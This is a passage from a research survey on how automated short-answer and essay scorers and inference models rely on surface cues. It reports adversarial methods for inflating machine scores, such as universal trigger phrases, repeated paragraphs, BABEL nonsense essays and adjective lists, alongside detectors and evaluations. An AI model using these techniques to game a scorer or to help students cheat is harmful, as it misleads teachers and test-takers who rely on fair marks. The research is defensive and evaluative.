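| Unseen domains | 2,228 | about 340 | 335 |

On two of the three test sets, a single phrase did nearly as well as the best of several hundred insertions chosen separately for each answer. The researchers picked the phrase for its results on each test set, which inflates its measured performance, but picking the best insertion for each answer inflates the insertions' performance much more.

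A short script could find the same trigger in every answer, and a teacher would notice it too. But a teacher might miss it in a single answer, particularly before something like "that it stay the scratch", which was already odd English. A student could also alternate between triggers, since "none would", "none varies" and "none elsewhere" worked similarly well on the unseen answers. Filighera and colleagues later asked human graders to judge answers with inserted adjectives and adverbs, but no one appears to have done the same with trigger phrases.

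*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) looked for trigger phrases that read more naturally than gibberish. Phrases found on a simpler network lowered the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier by 14 to 51%. A natural phrase would still expose a student who used it in every answer, but adjectives and adverbs can vary from one answer to the next.

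## Essay scorers that reward length and vocabulary

Essay tests usually assess writing quality as well as content, so a vivid or exact adjective can fairly earn a higher mark. Even a word like "immediately", which a teacher would have no reason to credit in a science answer, might earn credit in an essay. This makes it harder to tell when an added word has fooled an essay scorer.

### When vocabulary belongs in the mark

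ETS, which runs the GRE admission test for graduate schools, has scored essays with a program called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) introduced the second version, which uses a small set of features that can stay the same for every topic. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) lists eleven features. Nine describe the quality of the writing, including its grammar, organisation and range of vocabulary. The other two compare the essay's words with those in high- and low-scoring essays on the same topic. A regression on human-marked essays sets the weight of each feature.

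The two content features add little. When ETS researchers left them out, e-rater's correlation with a human rater on one GRE task fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, while two human raters correlated at 0.74. The researchers concluded that the human raters had not given content much weight either. That doesn't necessarily follow, because students who write fluently may also argue better, and features of form would then also predict the quality of their arguments.

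Vocabulary features are also indirect. The National Council of Teachers of English notes in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* that some systems judge vocabulary by average word length and how common the words are in a collection of texts. These measures give a long, rare word the same value whether or not it fits the sentence.

A richer word justifies a higher mark only if the marking scheme covers vocabulary and the word makes its sentence clearer or more precise. To test a scoring program, trained raters and the program could each mark the essay with and without the word. If the program raises the mark for the word and the raters don't, the program is using a shortcut. The same test works for length. Essays with well-developed arguments tend to be longer, but repeating a paragraph adds length without developing the argument.

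### Experts and a nonsense generator against e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) invited writing experts to trick the e-rater program. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for, and wrote 63 essays on four GRE topics. For 54 of these, they predicted whether e-rater would give a higher or a lower score than the essay deserved. Two trained readers, who didn't know the writers' intentions, also scored each essay.

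Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. On a scale of 1 to 6, e-rater's score was above the readers' average by two points or more for eight essays, by one to one and a half points for twelve, and by half a point for six. The half-point differences are weak evidence, since they can arise when e-rater agrees with one reader and the other gives a point less. The writers were less successful at getting e-rater to score good essays too low, managing it with 10 of 24.

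Repetition was the most effective way to inflate a score. Some writers pasted in the same paragraphs several times, and others repeated a paragraph after rewording its first sentence, swapping a few key words and reordering the rest. Rambling or illogical essays could also score too high if they contained relevant words and complex sentences.

The experts wrote these essays to mislead e-rater, so the results don't show how often it misjudges ordinary ones. But ETS also found that e-rater scored real test-takers' essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, later research on such differences between groups suggested that e-rater was too lenient about grammatical errors and overvalued long essays.

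According to ETS's summary of the study by Powers and colleagues, later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters. On the GRE, e-rater only checked the mark a person had given. If the two disagreed, another person read the essay and the final mark came from the human raters alone, so a candidate who fooled only e-rater gained nothing.

Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the attack further with BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Given the keyword "privacy", it wrote, "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." The education blog Curmudgucation (2014) reports that a commercial writing product gave the whole essay 5.4 out of 6 and strong marks for "focus and meaning".

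On his *BABEL Generator* page, Perelman presents e-rater's scores for 38 BABEL essays, half for each of the two GRE tasks. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) reports that e-rater consistently gave BABEL essays 5 or 6 out of 6. But e-rater gave one a zero as off topic, with a warning that the essay was too long to score accurately.

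ETS responded with a detector, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They present this work as part of a continuing process in which developers evaluate new ways of gaming a scorer as they come to light. A patent of the same name, which Cahill and colleagues received in 2023, describes a classifier trained on both BABEL essays and essays people wrote in good faith.

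In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because he had built BABEL as a research tool and not for students. He wanted to show that students could put the features e-rater counts into any essay, however incoherent, and a detector for one generator's output does little to prevent that. But his argument also limits his evidence, since nonsense from a program doesn't show how many marks a student could gain by hand in an exam.

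### Padding, cutting and shuffling essays

Kabra and colleagues tested five scorers published by other researchers. One, EASE, uses handcrafted features, and the other four are neural networks, including one built on BERT. All were trained on ASAP-AES, a collection of about 13,000 essays by high school students on eight topics.

The researchers altered 2,600 essays, changing up to a quarter of each one's length. They added Wikipedia sentences, song lyrics, political speeches, true and false statements, or repeated sentences. They also deleted sentences, shuffled them, introduced grammatical errors, or replaced words with unsuitable synonyms, such as "grinning" for "happy".

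EASE scored 82% of the altered essays higher than the originals, though usually only slightly. A network that compares each essay with stored examples raised about half of the scores and lowered the rest. A recurrent network lowered about nine in ten, and the researchers considered it the most robust. However, its average reduction was 23 to 27% of the score range whether they had added, deleted or rewritten text, so it may have been reacting to change in general rather than to the quality of the writing.

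Irrelevant additions did about as well as relevant ones. To separate content from length, the researchers compared additions that made the essay longer with additions that kept its length constant. Lengthening the essay increased the number of higher scores by about 12% on average when the new text came at the start and 7% when it came at the end, but made no difference when it came in the middle.

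They also gave the scorers BABEL essays built from keywords in the questions. The table shows the essays' scores as a percentage of each topic's range, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 100 the highest.

| Scorer | Average over eight topics | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-based | 92 | 87 | 97 |
| Network with stored examples | 81 | 60 | 100 |
| EASE | 65 | 30 | 80 |
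| Recurrent network (LSTM-MoT) | 45 | 30 | 57 |
| SkipFlow, a recurrent network designed to capture coherence | 34 | 20 | 40 |

Three of the five models gave BABEL essays at least 60% of the score range, although Kabra and colleagues write that almost all of them did. The BERT-based scorer did worst, even though its developers had trained it to handle shuffled paragraphs and essays on the wrong topic.

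To find out whether the altered essays deserved lower marks, the researchers asked 200 people to score some of them. The share who scored the altered essay lower than the original ranged from 69% for shuffled sentences to 92% for song lyrics. For repeated sentences, 72% gave a lower mark, by an average of 16%. The paper also states that every annotator always gave the altered essay a lower score, which these percentages contradict. Still, most people penalised changes that several of the automated scorers had rewarded.

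As a defence, the researchers retrained scorers on altered essays, lowering the target scores by as much as people had. This helped only slightly.

### How much single words contribute

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tried to find out which words such scores depend on. They call a scorer overstable if large changes to an essay barely affect its score, and oversensitive if small changes affect it a lot. They tested SkipFlow, the network with stored examples and their own BERT scorer on 100 essays from each of the same eight topics.

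To divide a score among the words of an essay, they used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty input b and moves in small steps to the real essay x, measuring at each step how strongly the score F responds to each input:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα.

For a simple scorer such as F = 2x₁ + 3x₂, an essay with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 scores 3.5, and the method attributes 2 points to the first input and 1.5 to the second. In a neural network, the attributions also add up to the essay's score minus the score for the empty input.

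The researchers then deleted the words with the lowest attributions. BERT's agreement with human raters stayed at or above 95% of its original value after they removed one word in four, and the other two scorers stayed above that level with even more words removed. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by only 2 to 10%, and shuffling the words had a similar effect. Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers treat an essay largely as an unordered collection of words. But most of BERT's attribution fell on the special markers that the tokeniser adds, which makes it hard to tell which words mattered.

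They also checked the common claim that scorers reward obscure vocabulary. In BABEL essays, rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" received negative attributions, while more common words such as "celebration" received positive ones. This is evidence against the claim for these three networks, but not for a scorer that explicitly measures word rarity.

To test for oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues used Wallace and colleagues' method to search for universal triggers. One unusually strong trigger, "loyalty gratitude friendship", raised SkipFlow's scores for every essay on one topic, by an average of half the scale. The paper says that adding three words can change the scores of about 99% of essays, but in its detailed results for five topics, three-word triggers raised 41% to 100% of scores, with an average of 68%. Two expert raters thought that essays with triggers deserved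 slightly lower scores.

Triggers that raised scores contained twice as many adjectives as those that lowered them. This fits the insertion experiments on short answers, but the researchers didn't test whether the adjectives caused the difference in scores.

They attribute the effect to correlations in the training data, which they measure with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, score) = log[p(score | word) / p(score)].

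In one topic, for example, "homesickness" had a PMI of 1.78 with the top score. But many triggers were rare words, for which PMI can be misleading. If a word appears in only one essay, p(score | word) is 1 for whatever score that essay received, so the PMI is high even if the word has no real link to the score. The researchers also write that the most harmful triggers had the lowest PMI, the opposite of what their explanation predicts.

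Singla and colleagues propose detecting altered essays instead of making the scorer robust. Trigger words received about three times the attribution of normal words, so they trained a small network to recognise this pattern. It classified 94.3% of test essays correctly, including essays with triggers it had not seen in training. To catch shuffled or meaningless text, they used a language model to measure how predictable the wording is.

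Half of the essays used to test the trigger detector contained a trigger, a far higher share than a real exam would have. On one topic, the detector found 99% of the triggers, and 84% of the essays it flagged contained one. It therefore also flagged about 19% of the essays without a trigger. If only 1 in 100 essays had a trigger, about 95% of the flagged essays would not contain one. The detector could still help choose essays for a person to read, but a flag alone would not justify an accusation of cheating.

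### Lists of adjectives and adverbs

A student who can't compute a scoring model's gradients may still notice what kind of writing gets good marks. In *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) simulated such a student with a linear model. They trained it on 72 handcrafted features of Brazilian Portuguese essays written for ENEM, the national university entrance exam. Each essay can earn up to 1,000 points, 200 for each of five skills.

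For three of the five skills, adverbs had the largest positive weight, followed by the proportion of adjectives. The researchers therefore wrote texts full of adverbs and adjectives and gave them to neural scorers that had not been used to build the linear model. The table shows the total scores. A score of 600 would usually be enough to pass a Brazilian school assignment.

| Text | Linear model | Fine-tuned BERT | Fine-tuned Phi-3 |
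|---|---|---|---|
| List of ten adverbs | 800 | 360 | 80 |
| List of twelve adjectives | 800 | 360 | 240 |
| Adverb list, four times | 800 | 440 | 400 |
| Adjective list, four times | 800 | 440 | 440 |
| Sentence with many adverbs, 40 times | 1,000 | 640 | 320 |
| Sentence with many adjectives, 40 times | 920 | 640 | 240 |
| Generic conclusion with many of both, seven times | 800 | 800 | 560 |

BERT's score of 800 for the repeated conclusion was effectively the highest it could give, because its training data contained few perfect marks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a chatbot model that the researchers prompted without further training, gave the adjective list 640 points but gave the repeated adjective sentence 0.

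These results show that the scorers accept texts that deserve a zero, but they don't show that adjectives and adverbs are the reason. BERT gave the two short lists identical marks for every skill, so 360 may just be what it gives any short list of words. Silveira and colleagues didn't try a list of nouns, which would have shown whether the type of word mattered. They also wrote each text from scratch, so the results don't show how much a few extra adjectives would add to the score of a student's essay.

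### Doubled essays and high-scoring words

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, ETS researchers Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested how additions to real essays affect a model's scores. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 15,528 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection. On 10,356 test essays, the model agreed closely with human scores on a scale of 1 to 6 (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.87). The researchers then altered the test essays and measured the average change in score.

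| Change to the essay | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Whole essay repeated once | +0.93 |
| Whole essay repeated twice | +1.28 |
| Three impressive but empty sentences added | −0.05 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Words typical of low-scoring essays added | −0.13 |
| Lines of text put in random order | −0.06 |
| Words put in random order | −2.10 |

Nearly 80% of essays scored at least one point higher when their text was repeated once. Essays that people had rated 3 gained 0.99 points on average, while those rated 6 gained only 0.27 because their scores had little room to rise.

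Vocabulary had almost no effect. The researchers chose the high-scoring words by how much more likely they were to occur in essays scored 4 to 6 than in weaker ones, but adding them slightly lowered the score. Words typical of weak essays, many of them misspelled, lowered it by only 0.04 points more. This is close to the comparison missing for short answers, where the added words would be similar in length but differ in their association with the label. It suggests that for this model, a word's association with high marks matters very little outside a suitable context.

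However, Ravindran and Choi added the words as a list at the end of the essay instead of inserting adjectives before nouns, where they could change the meaning of a sentence or at least look as if they belonged. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that well-placed adjectives could raise a score.

The large drop after shuffling the words also contradicts Singla and colleagues' description of a scorer that ignores word order. The models and training data differed in several ways. The results possibly conflict because DeBERTa was trained on over 15,000 essays, while Singla and colleagues had fewer than 2,000 for each topic.

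Repetition, however, fooled DeBERTa just as it had fooled e-rater more than twenty years earlier. Ravindran and Choi acknowledge that a simple program can find exact copies. But some of the experts who fooled e-rater had reworded and rearranged their repeated paragraphs, and a search for exact copies would miss many of those.

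## Inference models that answer from one sentence alone

In SciEntsBank, pupils wrote their answers first and annotators labelled them afterwards. For the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers received a label first and wrote a sentence to fit it. As a result, their wording varied so clearly with the label that a classifier can often guess the label from the written sentence alone.

### Sentences written to fit a label

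For SNLI, the workers saw photograph captions, which served as premises. For each caption, a worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. The dataset labels these entailment, neutral and contradiction. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its hypotheses, in the same order, were that at least three people are on a loading dock, that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and that she is not taking money for any of them. MNLI uses the same method with premises from many genres of text.

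Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that workers wrote hypotheses using quick methods that differed by label. Using the hypotheses alone, they trained a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. The table compares its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label.

| Test set | Most common label | Classifier without the premise |
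|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Researchers call such a classifier a hypothesis-only baseline, and call the patterns it exploits annotation artifacts. In the same year, Adam Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did better on six of ten inference datasets than always guessing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

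Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, argues that researchers should compare inference models with the hypothesis-only score instead of the 33% expected from random guessing. The network ELECTRA-Small reached 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. But the hypothesis-only score depends on the classifier, since Gururangan and colleagues' simpler classifier scored higher.

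### Modifiers for neutral, negation for contradiction

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) counted the words in the hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. The table shows some of the words that most strongly indicate one label.

| Word | Occurrences | Label it points to | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| tall | 418 | neutral | 85% |
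| sad | 322 | neutral | 81% |
| first | 298 | neutral | 87% |
| favorite | 180 | neutral | 88% |
| professional | 149 | neutral | 83% |
| sleeping | 1,747 | contradiction | 84% |
| Nobody | 592 | contradiction | 93% |
| No | 134 | contradiction | 93% |
| Humans | 128 | entailment | 95% |
| least | 78 | entailment | 92% |

A word unrelated to the label would have a share of about 33%. By Gardner and colleagues' test, "tall" has a z-statistic of about 22, compared with 7.5 for "higher" in the science answers.

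Many of the words associated with the neutral label are modifiers. To write a neutral hypothesis, a worker needs a statement that fits the photograph but that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. The worker can easily produce one by repeating part of the caption and adding a detail. If the caption mentions a man, the worker can make him tall, sad or a professional. The worker can also add a purpose, as in the example of the bamboo seller's family. In an example from Román Jaimes, the caption described a man doing tricks on his dirt bike, and the worker wrote that he was practising for BMX.

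To write a contradiction, a worker can deny the caption. In another of Román Jaimes's examples, "A boy in a large pool" becomes "Nobody is in a pool". The words "nobody is" occur together 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in a contradiction. Workers also replaced the activity in the caption with an incompatible one, such as sleeping, which rules out nearly everything else that people do in photographs. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that "cat" is common in contradictions because so many captions describe dogs.

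Entailments tend to be vaguer than their premises. Workers replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". Some just removed words. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is therefore also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

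The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses mentioned "animals outdoors", puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets "sitting on a couch". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

Modifiers are also linked to the neutral label for a logical reason. Removing an adjective from a true sentence usually leaves it true, but adding one can introduce information that the premise doesn't support. A hypothesis about a tall man follows only from a premise that gives or implies his height, and presumably few captions do. In Eisenstein's terms, "tall" is therefore more like "amazing" than "pizza". It becomes a shortcut if the model answers "neutral" without checking the premise for the man's height.

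In the science answers, adjectives tend to appear with the label "correct", the counterpart of entailment, whereas in SNLI they appear with "neutral". The same kind of word can therefore cue opposite decisions, depending on who wrote the text and why. This makes it harder to explain why inserted modifiers could push BERT towards entailment on MNLI and RTE, where they lowered its accuracy by 10 to 12 points.

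No single word explains much of the hypothesis-only score. "Tall", for example, occurs in only about 0.3% of the pairs that Proebsting and Poliak examined. When they limited a naive Bayes classifier to the ten most informative words, it was barely more accurate on SNLI than always guessing the most common label. To score well, a classifier has to combine many cues, each of which helps with only a few examples.

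### Individual workers and machine writers

Some of the traces could come from individual workers' habits instead of shared ones. About 380 people wrote MNLI's roughly 400,000 matched examples, an average of more than 1,000 each. If researchers split such data at random, the same people's sentences end up in both the training and test sets.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether BERT became more accurate when the input included who had written each example. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI and from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice dataset. The gain on CommonsenseQA, also multiple-choice, was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.12). They also trained BERT to recognise the five most productive writers from the text alone. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false identifications,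 was 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but less than 0.5 on MNLI.

They then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. On MNLI, the difference ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

Geva and colleagues checked whether the new writers' questions were just harder by moving 10 to 30% of a productive writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on the two multiple-choice datasets, so BERT had learned something about how the person writes. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI. The cues in MNLI therefore seem to be mostly habits that many workers share, and a test set written by new workers with the same instructions would probably contain them too.

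Labels are even easier to predict from hypotheses written by language models. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. A BERT classifier given only the resulting hypotheses labelled 86 to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the human ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set that GPT-4 generated, which has only about 45,000 contradictions. Newer language models may write more varied sentences.

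Other ways of collecting hypotheses leave weaker cues but don't remove them entirely. For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI, 2019), people had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model. In the last two of its three rounds, a RoBERTa model trained on this dataset reached only about 42% accuracy from the hypothesis alone. But it reached only about 43% with both sentences, so it made little use of the premise.

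*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) built a Hebrew dataset largely from existing texts. For example, a human-written summary became an entailed hypothesis, an edited version of it became a contradiction, and a hypothesis from a different document became a neutral one. Models that saw only the hypothesis were 41 to 42% accurate on this dataset, compared with 47 to 58% on the older HebNLI.

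### Rules that match words but not meanings

A model can also look at both sentences without comparing what they mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposed three such rules, or heuristics, that a model might learn from MNLI:

- **Lexical overlap:** A premise entails any sentence that uses only its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
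- **Subsequence:** A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

To check whether models use these rules, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS. They filled 30 sentence templates with different words to make 30,000 pairs. Half of the pairs for each rule are entailments, as the rule predicts, and the rest are not. The table shows how many MNLI training examples support or contradict each rule, and how a BERT model trained on MNLI did on HANS. The counts overlap because each rule includes the cases of the one below it.

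| Rule | MNLI examples that support it | MNLI examples that contradict it | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

The same BERT model scored 84% on the MNLI test set. Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so the model did far worse than chance where the rules fail. It rejected none of the pairs in which the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

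In MNLI, the rules give the right answer in 89 to 95% of the cases to which they apply, so training rarely penalizes a model for using them. Even the exceptions may not help much, because a model could keep the overlap rule and learn to answer "contradiction" when the premise has a negation and the hypothesis does not. This pattern accounts for 133 of the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule.

HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers got 76% right, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the remaining crowd workers did about equally well whether the rules were right (75%) or wrong (77%), so their mistakes don't look like BERT's.

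### A near-human score from cue words

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined a test on which BERT seemed to understand arguments almost as well as people. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that connect the reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

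The larger version of BERT scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, compared with 80% for people without training in the task. Its median score was 71%.

Niven and Kao looked for words that could give away the answer by counting how many items have a given word in only one of the two warrants, and how often that warrant is correct. "Not" occurs in only one warrant in 64% of the items, and choosing that warrant is correct 61% of the time. A model that followed this rule and guessed on the other items would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57%.

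In the test set, the same rule would score only about 52%, so "not" alone can't explain BERT's result. There were many other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot". When BERT saw only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, so Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to cues in the reasons and claims. This is weak evidence, since gains in the best scores of separate sets of runs can't necessarily be added together.

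Niven and Kao's balanced test set is more convincing. Each wrong warrant in the dataset was written to support the opposite claim, so they could add a second copy of each item with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. For example, if the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is right in one copy and wrong in the other, so any rule that looks only at the warrants scores exactly 50%.

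BERT averaged 50% on this set, and its best run reached 53%. If it still got about 71% of the original items right, it must have got only about 29% of the negated ones right, which means it usually chose the same warrant whichever claim it was given. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. But it had only 1,210 training examples, and with more it might have learned how negating a claim changes the answer.

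### Newer models on the same kinds of test

BERT still fails on HANS after standard training on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured 9.5% accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule is wrong. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), BERT predicted entailment for 94.7% of all HANS pairs. Newer and larger models do better. Min and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without training it on MNLI. Gao, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 MNLI examples in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026).

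| Model | Training on MNLI | HANS, all pairs | HANS, pairs where the rules are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Min and colleagues) | full training set | 52% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Gao and colleagues) | 1,000 examples | 69.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Gao and colleagues) | 1,000 examples | 72.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o (Min and colleagues) | none | 82% | not reported |

The two fine-tuned models scored at least 92% on MNLI and 99% on the HANS pairs where the rules are right, but did worse than chance where the rules are wrong. GPT-4o may have done better because it had no training on MNLI to reinforce the rules. But it is also a different model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the training or the model explains the result. All three models date from 2024.

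A similar test from 2025, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, uses sentences with nested clauses, like its title. On its hardest questions about very complex sentences, a Claude model answered 18.0% correctly when the sentence was plausible. Letting the model reason before answering raised this to 58.8%. On implausible sentences, where guessing from what usually happens is less useful, reasoning first raised accuracy from 15.6% to 60.8%.

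Ordinary MNLI scores reveal little about such weaknesses in large models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) checked 40 wrong answers by the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) and found that the right label was at least somewhat open to interpretation in every case.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether current models can still use the cues in MNLI. They removed all the nouns from both sentences, which makes many items difficult or impossible for people. The hypothesis about the bamboo seller, for example, would lose "woman", "money" and "sticks" but keep "not". They then calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model retained:

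R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c).

Here s_clean is the accuracy on the original items, s_pert is the accuracy after the change, and c is the accuracy from guessing. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MNLI and had an R of 63, meaning about 68% accuracy without nouns.

The seven language models that answered directly retained 36 to 70% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to fool a model. Size made little difference, as the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 3 retained 68% and 70% on MNLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, showed a smaller gap between the datasets, retaining 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This result is less certain because the model was tested on only 400 items from each dataset.

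The models might also have recognised MNLI items from their pretraining data. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found far more of ANLI's premises (over 70% in the first two rounds) than of MNLI's (21%) in OLMo's public pretraining data. Across 80 comparisons, models did not maintain their performance better on items whose premises they had probably seen.

To rule out memorisation, the researchers also created 368 new items, most from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items than on those written to avoid the cues. The pattern reversed when the researchers instead removed function words, which carry cues such as negation.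 So larger and newer models can still exploit these cues when they lack better information.

### Whether the dataset or the model is at fault

A hypothesis-only classifier can use only cues in the hypothesis, while a model that sees both sentences may not need them. The classifier's score therefore shows how well a model can predict a dataset's labels from those cues alone, but it is weak evidence of whether another model relies on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accordingly conclude that their results reveal more about the benchmarks than about the models.

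The same problem arises with multiple-choice tests. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images with ten possible answers each, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy without the image or the question. It adds that a language model doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts when it is given the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that success without the question can require skill, such as inferring the missing question.

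*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested BERT and two similar models that had learned from complete MNLI pairs, removing the premises only at test time. Their accuracy fell to about 35%, the same as always choosing the most common label, while an older type of network still reached 45%. This may support the models' defenders, because it could mean that BERT had not learned to use the cues in the hypotheses. The drop could also have occurred because a missing premise is unlike anything in BERT's training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that incomplete input can make a model give nearly every item the same label, and a BERT model that did so could score about 35% whatever it had learned.

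Gururangan and colleagues gave three inference models both sentences and split the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The easy items make up 67% of the test set and about 72% of that model's correct answers, so they contribute only slightly more than their share, although the researchers attribute most of the models' success to them. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would do much worse than 72.7% on the hard items, so this model must have used the premise as well. The gap between its two scores could partly reflect items that are hard for other reasons.

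HANS and the balanced argument test answer the objection better because they give the model all the information it needs and remove only the usual link between cue and label. BERT's failures on them show how the trained model itself makes decisions, as do Ravuru and Srivastava's edits of individual MNLI cues. However, the training data can still be the cause of these failures. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. They had already suspected that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, but that the MNLI examples had not shown how the distinction matters for inference.

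Even if the dataset is to blame, removing the easy examples may not fix it. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels instead.

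## Planted cues and what they do inside a classifier

When a classifier learns from a dataset such as MNLI, researchers have to work out afterwards which cues it uses. They can instead plant a cue by adding a word or name to some of the training texts and pairing it with one label before training. If the model later makes mistakes when that word or name appears, they already know the likely cause.

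### Words that accompany the real cause

"Spielberg" often appears in positive film reviews because critics liked many of the director's films. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) found that a simple classifier gave the name a large positive weight, even though the name itself doesn't make a review positive.

To separate such words from real evidence, Wang and Culotta searched the data for sentences that used a different word in a similar context. They matched a sentence that ended "under the direction of Spielberg" with one that ended "under the direction of Kevin", and both were positive. They also matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", which was positive, with "it's rare to see a movie that", which was negative. This suggests that "refreshing" affects the label and "Spielberg" does not.

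Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the reviews that mention Spielberg positive, but only 50% of the others. It may be responding to the name, or only to words like "brilliant" that appear in the same reviews. To find out, researchers have to change the name and leave the rest of the review unchanged.

### How to plant a cue

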